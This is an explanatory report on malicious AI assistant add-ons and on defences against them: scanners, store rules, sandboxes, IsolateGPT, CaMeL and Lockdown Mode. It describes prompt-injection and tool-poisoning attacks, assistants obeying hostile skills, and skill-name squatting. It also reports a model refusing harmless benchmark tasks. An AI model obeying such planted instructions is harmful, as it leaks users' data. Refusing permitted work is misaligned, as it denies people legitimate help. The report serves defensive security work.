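Antivirus companies have spent decades learning to recognise conventional malware, but a Chrome extension that reports every page its user visits may contain no file that resembles it. Moreno and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged only 1% of 5,647 extensions. However, they looked up each file by its fingerprint, and 95% of the files had never been uploaded to VirusTotal. Of the 270 that had, at least one engine flagged 83, or about 31%. The 1% figure is therefore low mostly because so few of the extensions had been uploaded.

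### MalSkills and 150,108 skills

Each file in a malicious skill can look harmless on its own. The instructions might tell the assistant to gather diagnostic information, a settings file might list what to include, and a script might send the result to a support address. A reviewer discovers the theft only by noticing that the list includes the user's passwords and tracing them to the script.

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for this problem. The scanner first extracts every sensitive operation, such as reading a file or contacting a server, from the code, instructions and settings. It then builds a graph linking the operations that handle the same data. Finally, it uses fixed rules and a language model to judge whether the linked operations amount to an attack.

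In a test on 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones. Removing the language model from the final stage raised false alarms from five to 49. Rules alone could detect a command that downloads and runs a program, but they were poor at distinguishing a normal installation from an attack.

Cisco's Skill Scanner, the best of the five competing tools, caught slightly more of the malware but had a 23% false-alarm rate. The weakest tool caught four of the 100 malicious skills.

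Wang and colleagues then ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven public registries, and it flagged 620. Two of the researchers independently examined each flagged skill, a third settled their disagreements, and they confirmed 400 as malicious. The other 220 included many harmless skills that installed software or logged in to remote services. When the paper appeared, the registries had not yet confirmed the researchers' findings.

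Of the 400 skills, 262 came from three registries that already advertised some form of security checking, including 230 from ClawHub. This is good evidence that those checks missed a meaningful number of malicious skills. Nobody knows how many the checks had already blocked, so the share they missed can't be calculated.

MalSkills had a precision of about 65% on the registries, compared with 95% in the smaller test. Precision fell even though the false-alarm rate dropped from 5% to about 0.15%, assuming that nearly all the unflagged skills were harmless. This happened because malicious skills made up half of the test set but only about one in 375 skills on the registries.

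### Why most alarms can be false

When malicious add-ons are rare, most alarms from even a very accurate scanner can be false. Suppose exactly 400 of the 150,108 skills are malicious. A scanner detects 96.5% of them, the rate Google reported for WebEval, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless skills, a rate assumed for this example.

The scanner catches 400 × 0.965 = 386 malicious skills and misses 14. There are 149,708 harmless skills, and 1% of them is about 1,497. Its precision is therefore:

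386 ÷ (386 + 1,497) ≈ 20.5%

The scanner classifies 99% of all skills correctly, but four out of five of its alarms are false. Checking all 1,883 alarms at ten minutes each would take one person about 314 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.26% for even half of the alarms to be correct.

More generally, if *b* is the share of skills that are malicious (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

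precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Because *b* is tiny, precision depends much more on *f* than on *d*. Raising detection from 96.5% to 100% in the example would add only 14 true alarms, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove almost 750 false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to real scanners. Huang, Quan and colleagues (*SkillScreen*, 2026) trained a small language model to score a skill from its main instruction file. They compared it with larger models that were only prompted to judge each skill. The table applies some of their measured rates to the same collection of 150,108 skills.

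| Scanner and setting | Malicious skills caught, of 400 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 96.5% detection, 1% false alarms | 386 | 1,497 | 20.5% |
| Same detection, 0.1% false alarms | 386 | 150 | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5: 72.1% detection, 0.7% false alarms | 288 | 1,048 | 21.6% |
| SkillScreen, default: 95.6% detection, 3.3% false alarms | 382 | 4,940 | 7.2% |
| SkillScreen, set to detect 99%: 22.6% false alarms | 396 | 33,834 | 1.2% |

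These rates come from a collection in which most skills were malicious, so they may not hold in a real store. MalSkills had far fewer false alarms in real registries than its test had suggested. SkillScreen could do worse in a real store than in its test, because its false-alarm rate at the 99% setting rose to about 50% on skills from sources not in its training data. Huang and colleagues describe that setting as a way to sort skills for further checking, not as an alarm.

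The last two rows show that moving SkillScreen from its default to the 99% setting catches 14 more malicious skills but adds nearly 29,000 false alarms. That could still be worthwhile if one of the 14 had a million users. A store could apply the stricter setting only to its most popular skills, where each miss does the most harm and there are few enough alarms for people to check.

False alarms also harm developers. A store that automatically blocked everything in the first row would reject 1,497 legitimate skills to stop 386 bad ones. Some developers of the legitimate skills would appeal, and others would move to a registry that doesn't scan.

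### What OpenAI and Google promise

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the published rules for ChatGPT's plugin directory, address many of the problems researchers have found. Publishers must verify their identity as individuals or businesses. Plugins may collect only the data they need and may not ask for passwords or other credentials. Their descriptions may not ask for secrets, hide behaviour, override the platform's safeguards or persuade the model to prefer one plugin over another. That last rule would forbid the instruction that sent every travel question to Expedia in 2023.

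Developers must also label each tool to show whether it only reads data, whether it can cause irreversible changes and whether it can reach the open internet. They must list every operation as a separate tool, so that a reviewed tool can't give access to operations nobody has examined. The guidelines state that the labels do not replace access controls or human confirmation.

Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a developer who submits a tool server must also supply a demo account and test requests. OpenAI copies the names, descriptions, schemas and labels of the server's tools and reviews that copy. It rejects the plugin if the test results are wrong or the labels don't match the tools' behaviour.

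After a plugin is published, OpenAI periodically fetches its tool definitions again. A new tool becomes available only after it passes automated checks, and users keep the old definition of a changed tool until the new one passes. This would address some of the silent changes described earlier. To move a server to another host, a developer has to submit a new plugin.

This process does not cover the server's own code, and OpenAI acknowledges that server changes take effect before a scan can discover them. Skills are easier to control because OpenAI holds the files, scans them automatically and requires a new review when the developer changes them.

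| What OpenAI promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| It "may perform automated scans or manual reviews" | Whether a person examines every plugin |
| It scans all skills automatically | How many malicious skills the scan catches, and how many harmless ones it flags |
| It checks tool definitions periodically | How often |
| It explains which checks a plugin failed, and developers can appeal | How long a review or an appeal takes |
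| It can remove any plugin at any time | How many it has removed, and for what reasons |

OpenAI could publish its scanner's detection and false-alarm rates without revealing how the scanner works, as Google did for WebEval. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since a full description of a scanner would help attackers.

Google's rules for the Chrome Web Store are similar in many ways. Moreno and colleagues report that the rules ban malicious products, deliberately obscured code, unnecessary permissions and near-duplicate extensions, and allow Google to suspend publishers who repeatedly break them. Google also publishes whether it removed an extension for malware, a policy violation or a minor policy violation. OpenAI's two documents describe no equivalent record for plugins.

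These labels have let outsiders check how well Google enforces its rules. Moreno and colleagues found that 11% of the probable violations still in the store came from publishers who had already had an extension taken down. Enforcement worked much better after Google specifically banned repetitive wallpaper extensions in 2021, and by 2024 it had removed nearly all of those in the largest groups. Moreno and colleagues suspect this was easier because the extensions had words such as "wallpaper" or "new tab" in their names. OpenAI's rule against steering the model is harder to enforce with keyword searches, because an honest description also has to tell the model when to use the tool.

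## Isolating add-ons and limiting where data can go

Store reviews miss some malicious add-ons, so an assistant has to stay reasonably safe even with a bad one installed. A sandbox limits what an add-on's code can reach. Context isolation keeps one add-on's text away from the model while the model works with another. Data-flow control tracks private and untrusted information and determines which tools may receive it. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* cites the systems IsolateGPT and CaMeL as examples of isolation and data-flow tracking, respectively.

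### Confining the code

Every program relies on the operating system to open files and make network connections. An operating-system sandbox gives the system a list of what one program may reach, and the system blocks access to everything else. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and Landlock does it on Linux. When Huang and colleagues ran Anthropic's Git server under Seatbelt, their rules let it read and write in the project folder but only read its software libraries. The server still accepted a request for a private file elsewhere on the disk, but the system refused to open the file.

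A container gives a program its own file system and network settings, so it can read the user's files only if someone shares them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every tool server in a container or virtual machine with a read-only file system, a list of approved network addresses and none of the host computer's credentials. The last rule keeps a server from inheriting the user's other credentials when it starts.

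WebAssembly is a format for compiled code. A WebAssembly program starts with no access to files or the network, and the software running it grants each ability separately through an interface called WASI. This is cleaner than taking access away from an ordinary program, but someone has to compile the tool for WebAssembly or write an adapter.

By default, assistants confine their own code more tightly than they confine local tool servers. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes network access in Codex as something the developer grants and can limit to a list of domains. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, ChatGPT apps that display their own interface run under default network restrictions, although these can't confine the program on the developer's server. A tool server on the user's machine usually has no such limits. Huang and colleagues point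 out that the approval prompt covers the model's proposed call, not the files the server can open once it is running.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for testing tool servers before anyone adopts them. The prototype plants recognisable fake secrets in files and settings, runs the server, and searches for the secrets in the text the model would read. Where possible, it runs the server in WebAssembly with access to only one folder and selected settings, and no network access by default.

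The prototype caught 16 of 18 programs that the researchers had built to leak data or contact outside servers, and it raised no false alarms on 12 harmless ones. Only half of the 30 programs could run in WebAssembly. Of 100 popular MCP repositories, the prototype completed a basic run for only 35, mostly outside WebAssembly. Tan and colleagues advise putting an ordinary sandbox or container around untrusted servers that run outside it.

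The median scan took 3.2 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 24 seconds, mostly because the software took time to build and start. These times therefore don't measure how much a sandbox would slow an assistant in daily use.

In more thorough tests of 33 servers, 12 returned planted data to the model. One exposed a secret from its settings, while another repeated the tester's input in an error message, which isn't a flaw by itself. In a separate case, a tool whose description suggested no network use tried to contact an outside address, which a user would probably never have noticed. The test environment blocked the connection.

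Like permissions, a sandbox can be abused through the actions it allows. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that if a sandbox allows email, a planted instruction can still send private data in a plausible message. Two confined tools can also cause harm together. Huang and colleagues describe one tool that writes hostile content to a file and a second that reads it, each within its own limits.

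### IsolateGPT's separate contexts

Sandboxing each server doesn't stop text from different servers from mixing, because the same model reads all of it. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each app its own model instance and memory, much as Chrome's isolated worlds separate an extension's variables from a page's. They presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

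Suppose a user asks the assistant to email a report stored in a cloud drive. A central component, the hub, plans the task and decides that it needs the mail and drive apps. The hub starts an isolated environment, called a spoke, for the mail app and, with the user's permission, passes it the request and any personal data the app needs.

The mail app's model then requests a file. It can't contact the drive app directly and isn't told whether the user has one. The hub supplies a fixed format for the request, asks the user to approve the request, and passes it to the drive app in another spoke. The reply returns the same way, again with the user's approval. Ordinary software handles these exchanges and drops messages in the wrong format. No language model controls this step, so the wording of a hostile message can't make it break the rules.

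The hub also compares each request with its original plan. If the user asked only for a summary of recent mail and the mail app requests a tax return, the permission screen shows a warning.

Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT with 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to control another, steal its data or steal data from the assistant. On a comparable system without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission screen, which always carried a warning, and these could succeed only if the user approved.

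How much this protects people therefore depends on how they respond to the warnings, which the study didn't test. If they approved 84% of the requests, as phone users did in Bonné and colleagues' study, up to about 6.4% of the attacks could succeed. The warnings would presumably lower that figure, but frequent prompts could raise it again.

In one case study using Gmail and Google Drive, a hostile email told the assistant to send a sensitive document to the attacker and delete the evidence. The attack worked without isolation, but IsolateGPT stopped it at the request for the document. In another, a malicious ride-sharing app added $10 to a competitor's fares whenever the user compared prices. Under IsolateGPT, the app's instructions applied only in its own spoke, so the competitor's fare stayed correct.

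IsolateGPT was slower than the system without isolation, but it answered just as many requests. Both answered every request that involved one app, or several apps that didn't exchange data, and 95% of those in which apps had to work together.

| Type of request | Time without isolation | Time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
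| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

With IsolateGPT, about three-quarters of the 103 requests took less than 30% longer, but those using several apps took about twice as long on average. The test approved every permission automatically, so these times don't include the time a person would spend reading the permission screens. On a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT also cost about 1.85 times as much to run. Wu and colleagues started each spoke from scratch and expected that keeping spokes open would save time.

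IsolateGPT is not designed to prevent attacks within a single app. A hostile email can still take over the mail app's model, which has access to the whole mailbox. The user's main remaining protection is that IsolateGPT asks for approval before an app does anything irreversible, such as sending a message.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that can act but doesn't read untrusted text and another that reads it but can't act.

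Suppose the user asks the assistant to email a colleague, Anna, the due date of a supplier's latest invoice. The privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the user's mail. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the date and emails it to Anna. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the date, but it has no tools, so it can't carry out a planted instruction.

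CaMeL runs the program through its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks those records against a policy. For example, a policy could stop the mail tool from sending anything derived from a private document to someone who isn't allowed to read the document.

A hostile sentence in the invoice therefore can't add a new step, such as forwarding the user's contracts. It can still make the quarantined model return the wrong date, or affect which branch the program takes if the plan contains more than one.

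Tallam and Miller cite a 67% completion rate for the early version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks and prompt injections. More recent results vary widely. For *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models in October 2026 on industrial maintenance tasks and a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several assistants.

| Model | Industrial tasks completed, without and with CaMeL | Office tasks completed, without and with CaMeL | Successful attacks, without and with CaMeL |
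|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4%, 67.0% | 91.1%, 84.4% | 1.5%, 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5%, 82.1% | 86.6%, 73.2% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2%, 64.3% | 78.4%, 38.1% | 36.1%, 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9%, 55.4% | 76.3%, 42.3% | 24.6%, 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3%, 20.5% | 27.8%, 13.4% | 2.1%, 0.0% |

The office figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because it refused the other 52 even though they were harmless. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised the benchmark as a security test.

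CaMeL nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-4.1, but it also halved the number of office tasks GPT-4.1 completed. With GPT-5.5, it lowered task completion by 13 percentage points, and the test could not show any security benefit because no attack had succeeded without CaMeL. CaMeL could still help strong models against attacks the benchmark didn't include. The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which people who could adapt their attacks beat every leading model. CaMeL's protection comes from the structure of the program, so it should hold up better against an attacker who keeps rewording an instruction.

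The researchers also left CaMeL's data policies switched off, so their results measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance, not the added protection or inconvenience of checking where data may go.

### Where a fixed plan falls short

Most of the failed tasks failed because the privileged model had to write its plan before the necessary information was available. If a user asks the assistant to read an accountant's email and do what it says, the plan can't specify the steps the email will call for. An ordinary assistant would read the email first and then choose its next step.

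Planning becomes much harder when the assistant operates a whole computer, because the screen changes and the plan has to anticipate many more possible outcomes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for the most developed version of the system averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

CaMeL also depends on the tool descriptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues count these among the trusted information that may shape the plan. That is reasonable for tools the provider wrote, but a dishonest add-on developer could use a poisoned description to add a step to the program. IsolateGPT has a similar weakness, because its hub depends on someone having reviewed the descriptions. A data policy might still block the harmful call, but the fixed plan alone gives little protection against tool poisoning.

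*SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's guarantees depend on a correct and complete policy for each tool. A company with 20 approved tools can manage this, but a public registry may have thousands. Letting developers write the policies for their own add-ons would save work, but a dishonest developer could write one that permits data theft.

Another criticism, from *CaMeLoT* (2026), is that CaMeL's rules apply to individual tool calls and can't naturally express requirements about a whole task. For example, a rule can check one payment but can't easily require that every payment eventually gets a receipt.

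Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that hostile text can become trusted when one assistant passes it to another, even if every assistant uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One assistant read the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction, and a second included the resulting text in its request to a third. The third treated that request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outsider as well.

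Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately and keeps the record of where the data came from. It reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, but lowered the average completion rate on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 percentage points. An add-on that contains its own assistant would need the same separation, which its developer would have to support.

### Newer attempts to keep assistants useful

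Other systems label data as private or untrusted and carry the labels forward as the assistant works. After the model reads a private letter, a cautious system labels everything the model writes as private, even a note that only gives today's date. The labels spread until the assistant can hardly send anything, a problem called label creep.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied how the labels spread in a simulation of assistants that share tasks. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few assistants helped contain the labels. So did dividing the work among more assistants, although the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of assistants. Sending everything through a central coordinator, a layout resembling IsolateGPT's hub, spread the labels further than direct connections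 did. No layout solved the problem, and the paper concluded that such systems also need safe ways to remove labels.

*Sightline* (2026) tries to keep only the labels of information that influenced a tool call. It removed significantly more label creep than six of the seven methods compared with it, and no attack got past its policy against untrusted influence. The tests used fairly small models, so the method may perform differently on a leading one.

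When a rule blocks a step, *APPA* (2026) looks for another permitted way to finish the task. None of 720 attacks succeeded, and the assistants completed 64.2% to 76.7% of their tasks. Without these recovery plans, an assistant completed only 35.0% of the tasks on a second benchmark, although attacks still failed. Much of APPA's usefulness therefore came from finding alternatives to blocked steps.

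*SecureClaw* (2026) lets the assistant choose its next step after each result, as an ordinary assistant does. It completed 59 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, while an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29. The adapted CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, whereas SecureClaw let a few through.

These results suggest that security and usefulness aren't a simple either-or choice, but they don't show which system is best, because the systems were tested with different models and mostly on different tasks. *APPA* skipped AgentDojo partly because leading models already resist that benchmark's standard attacks, so an attack success rate of zero on it is less impressive than it was in 2025.

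### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode turns features off to reduce the ways data can leave ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, browsing uses only saved copies of pages, so the assistant can't leak data by putting it in a live web request. The mode also disables deep research and agent mode and prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis.

On personal accounts and the business accounts that customers manage themselves, it blocks live access to outside services and actions that change them when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces with an administrator, it doesn't automatically disable every app. The administrator chooses which apps and actions remain, with this guidance from OpenAI:

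| Risk | App or action |
|---|---|
| High | Reading or writing through any untrusted app |
| High | Writing through a trusted app when an attacker might see the result |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result |
| Medium | Reading through a trusted app |
| Medium | Searching an index of company data that an administrator manages |

OpenAI's guidance doesn't list any app action as low risk. Even a read-only app can supply private data that an attacker then sends out some other way. The guidance rightly treats reading data through an untrusted app as high risk, because a search request sends the search terms to the app's developer.

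OpenAI introduced the mode on 13 February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare customers, and said that most people didn't need it. On 4 June, it extended the mode to personal accounts and self-managed business accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that these accounts could still use connectors with data ChatGPT had already copied, but not live connectors or write actions. Administrators could already control individual apps and actions in February, so the June change mostly gave people without an administrator stricter, simpler limits.

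The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reports that Lockdown Mode can't run alongside Developer Mode, the setting for connecting custom tool servers. This keeps some of the least-reviewed add-ons out of a locked-down account. But users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, so someone who needs a blocked app may do so for the very task that involves private data.

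Lockdown Mode doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the model. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes this limitation from OpenAI's original documentation, and the current version still includes it. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer. OpenAI also warns that data could leak through enabled apps or an unforeseen combination of features, and that the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex.

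### An email add-on that leaks private text

Suppose the invoice add-on from the earlier example has a dishonest developer. The user also has an honest cloud-drive add-on that can read a private contract. The table compares four ways private text could leave, assuming the mail add-on runs on the user's machine.

| Attempted leak | Sandbox that allows only the mail service | IsolateGPT | CaMeL with a good data policy |
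|---|---|---|---|
| The add-on's code uploads the mailbox to its developer's server | Blocks the connection | No protection | No protection |
| A stranger's email tells the model to send out the contract | No protection | Asks the user before the mail app can get the contract | Blocks it, because the plan has no such step |
| The add-on's description tells the model to include the contract in a mail search | No protection | Asks the user before the mail app can get the contract | May plan the step, but the policy blocks the transfer |
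| The add-on's code adds a hidden recipient to each message | No protection | No protection | No protection |

If the same add-on ran on its developer's server, the user's sandbox couldn't stop the upload in the first row, and the developer would already have any mail the server had fetched. IsolateGPT's warning is also less useful when the user's real task needs the drive, because the hub then treats a file request from the mail app as expected.

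The sandbox is probably the least disruptive of the three for an ordinary mail tool, but it would still break a feature that downloads invoices from suppliers' websites unless the user approved each site. IsolateGPT would roughly double the time for a task that uses both mail and the drive, and require the user to approve the exchange. CaMeL would handle a message to Anna fairly easily, but it might block a reply to an address found in an invoice, since an attacker could have put it there.

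On a personal account, Lockdown Mode could prevent several of these leaks by blocking the add-on's live access and its ability to send. Users would then have to open the mail program and send the reply themselves.

### When the add-on needs the access it abuses

Even with all of these defences, an add-on can misuse access it legitimately needs. A mail tool has to receive the message and contact the mail service, so the sandbox and the model's plan both allow the call. Malicious code in the tool can then add a hidden recipient, as postmark-mcp did. Even a rule that checks the recipients the model supplies would not catch this, because the model supplies only the correct address.

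A check has to come after the add-on has finished with the message. A company's mail service could reject messages to unfamiliar recipients or hold them for approval. Alternatively, the add-on could be limited to writing drafts, and a trusted tool from the assistant's provider could show the user the final recipients and send the message. Both options slow down routine email, and the second also requires the provider to build a separate sending tool.

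Neither isolating an add-on nor limiting where data can go would prevent the add-on from giving the user false information. If an add-on changes the bank details on an invoice, a data policy may stop the assistant from paying automatically, but the user can still read the wrong account number and make the payment themselves. For a large payment, it is safer to confirm the details with the supplier through another channel.

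Isolation still limits how much a dishonest developer can take through an add-on. If the mail service lets the user share only a folder of invoices with the add-on, the developer can steal those invoices but can't read the password-reset links in the rest of the mailbox.

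## Publisher identity, removal and responsibility

Someone who has chosen a trustworthy add-on can still install a stranger's copy of it by mistake. Names are easy to imitate, and many people now ask the assistant to find and install what they need, so the assistant can make the same mistake. Once researchers expose a harmful copy, a store can delist it quickly, but the store has much less control over copies already on people's computers.

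### Similar names and false affiliation

Voice assistants had this problem first. *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), by researchers at the University of Illinois, found that Alexa misheard certain words the same way every time, so a developer could receive requests meant for someone else's skill. In tests, this worked at least once for 25 of 27 skill names. The study did not show that anyone had exploited these errors against real users.

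An attacker can copy a project's whole appearance in a text catalogue. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a copy of a tool server that lets assistants read sleep and health data from an Oura ring. A criminal operation called SmartLoader spent months building GitHub accounts that made the copy look like an active community project. The copy, which installed a password stealer, then appeared on MCP Market, a public catalogue.

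In the Oura case, criminals faked the signs of popularity that developers look for, and a catalogue accepted their trojanized copy of the Oura server. Straiker says thousands of developers and users were exposed but doesn't say how many were infected. OffSeq's *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer* reports that the copy was still listed after the disclosure.

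Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill on the ClawHub store that posed as ClawHub's official tool. It had 7,743 downloads when Snyk found it on 2 February 2026. ClawHub removed it the next day, but later that day Snyk found a renamed version that already had nearly 100 installations. Snyk's advice to users gives the same publisher name for both versions, so removing the first listing apparently did not stop the publisher.

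The most recent case involves fake skills and plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the fakes worked like the popular originals, claimed to improve on them and infected Windows computers. The security company AIR, which named the campaign TrojanPony, traced it back to July and counted 487 affected repositories on 26 November.

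According to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), 413 of the 487 repositories were surviving copies of the malicious skills, 51 were connected with a fake computer game, 20 belonged to real developers whose repositories the attackers had hijacked, and three were fraudulent desktop apps. The count shows how widely the files had spread, but not how many people ran them. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and the researchers suspect someone had inflated that number.

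### Names that a model invents

An assistant can also pick a wrong name without an imitator, because language models sometimes make names up. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes react-codeshift, a software package that had never existed. By January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories referred to it, because people had copied and even translated skill files without checking the name. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, published an empty package under it, and saw downloads begin, including from assistants trying to install it.

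Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, measured how often AI models and assistants invent names of skills. They sent 15,000 requests for skills to 12 combinations of models and assistants, then searched the main registries and GitHub for every name returned. All 12 invented names, and the share of distinct names that didn't exist ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%, averaging about 36% for models alone and 37% for assistants.

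These rates count each name once, so they don't mean that a third of all answers were wrong. Many of the requests came from developer forums, and some of those had no suitable skill. But the average was still 29.4% on requests the researchers built from real skills, where a correct answer was available.

Invented names are most dangerous when they repeat, because an attacker can prepare for them. In repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned its most common invented name 7.8 times out of ten on average. More than one system produced 410 of the 5,669 invented names, and these accounted for 15.3% of all invented recommendations.

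*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) tested a related mistake, called HalluSquatting, in which the user asks for a real skill by name and the assistant looks for something else. OpenClaw, running Sonnet 4.6, tried to install 14 ClawHub skills ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts (90.7%), it chose a name that nobody had registered. The researchers had picked skills whose names seemed easy to get wrong, so this isn't an estimate for the whole store. However, one of them was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, and none of four models found it in 40 attempts.

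Spira and colleagues published only harmless listings and tested hostile versions on their own machines. The assistants usually carried out the hostile instructions, although OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 inspected the scripts first and ran them in only four of ten trials. The study shows that an assistant can fetch and obey the wrong skill, but it didn't test whether ClawHub's or GitHub's malware checks would have stopped an attacker from publishing a hostile one.

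The simplest fix is to make the assistant search before it fetches anything. Spira and colleagues found that this substantially reduced mistakes, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that web search did not solve the problem. Where the assistant searches may explain the difference. A web search for an invented name may find a real product with that name, which doesn't prove that a skill with that name exists. When Yuan and colleagues gave models information retrieved from real skills, the rate of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. Even then, the best system named the right skill only about one time in six, and avoided mistakes mostly by recommending nothing.

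### What proof of identity is worth

Stores have three main ways to prove where an add-on comes from, and none of them proves that the add-on behaves well.

| Measure | What it establishes | A case it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verified account | A known person or company owns the account | Cyberhaven, whose attackers published through the company's real account |
| Reserved name | Only the rightful owner can use that exact name | TrojanPony's "improved" copies, some of which had names of their own |
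| Digital signature | The files haven't changed since someone with the signing key approved them | A publisher who signs a malicious release |

TrojanPony shows that a signature alone may be weak evidence that software is safe. To start the infection, the attackers packaged a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ with a malicious file. The signature correctly identified the updater's maker but did not cover the malicious file.

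A genuine publisher can also distribute hostile text without knowing it. In 2025, someone used a proposed change to the public code of Amazon's coding extension, Amazon Q, to insert an instruction to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon then distributed the altered extension under its own name. UpGuard's *Six MCP Security Incidents Every Security Leader Should Know* says that the assistant carried out the instruction and that files were lost. Amazon said at the time that an error had stopped the code from running and that no customer resources were affected.

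Requiring proof of identity for each new account is still useful because it makes a ban harder to escape and gives victims a better chance of finding out whom to hold responsible. The publisher of the fake ClawHub tool needed only a new name to return within a day.

By late 2026, the main catalogues asked for very different amounts of proof:

| Catalogue | Who may publish | Control over names | Power to remove |
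|---|---|---|---|
| MCP registry | Anyone who controls a GitHub account or a web domain | Each name begins with that account or domain | Maintainers can mark an entry as deleted, but the program stays wherever its publisher hosts it |
| ClawHub | Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old | Researchers could claim unused names | Operators can delete skills and ban accounts |
| ChatGPT directory | A person or business whose identity OpenAI has verified | OpenAI rejects plugins published under an unverified personal or business name | OpenAI can remove any plugin without notice |
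| Anthropic's directory | Anyone with write access to the plugin's GitHub repository | One organisation per repository and folder | Anthropic can remove any add-on at any time |

The MCP registry's rule would stop a stranger from using Postmark's web domain in a server's name, but the stranger could still use the word "postmark" under their own account. Anthropic checks that a submitter can change the code in the repository, which rules out people who merely found it online. Whoever hijacked the 20 real repositories in the TrojanPony campaign could presumably have passed that check.

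Reserving the names that models tend to invent was still only a proposal. Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms register likely wrong names themselves and redirect them to the real add-on, as some companies do with misspelled web addresses. They also suggest forbidding two owners from using the same repository name, but that would be hard to introduce on GitHub, where unrelated projects share names and anyone may legitimately copy open-source code. Yuan and colleagues also want registries to reserve invented names, because these usually look nothing like a real skill's name and so filters for misspellings miss them.

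### What removal leaves behind

A store that discovers a malicious add-on can delist it, which stops new users from finding it there. When Google marks an extension as malware, Chrome also disables every installed copy automatically. Since Chrome 117, released in 2023, the browser has also notified users when an installed extension is no longer in the store for another reason, such as a policy violation. Microsoft's VS Code editor uninstalls extensions that Microsoft has blocked, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026).

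Google can do this because Chrome runs the extensions, identifies each one by a fixed code and regularly checks for blocked ones. An app in ChatGPT's directory is also fairly easy to switch off, since its calls pass through OpenAI's service. But once a user has copied a skill to a computer, an assistant can keep reading it after the listing is removed, and a renamed copy may not match any entry on a blocklist.

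The TrojanPony attacker's account no longer existed by the end of November, but the 413 copies were still on GitHub. On 29 November, skills.sh, the public registry that had also carried the Paperclip copies, still listed one fake with an install command and passing results from three scanners. A registry that only links to repositories can remove its own link, but GitHub has to remove the files, and neither can delete copies that people have already downloaded.

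Anthropic says that when a developer delists a plugin, people who installed it stop getting updates and their copy "may be removed". Leaving the copy in place makes sense if the developer has simply lost interest, but if the developer withdrew the plugin because of a security flaw, anyone who still has it keeps the flaw and won't get a fix.

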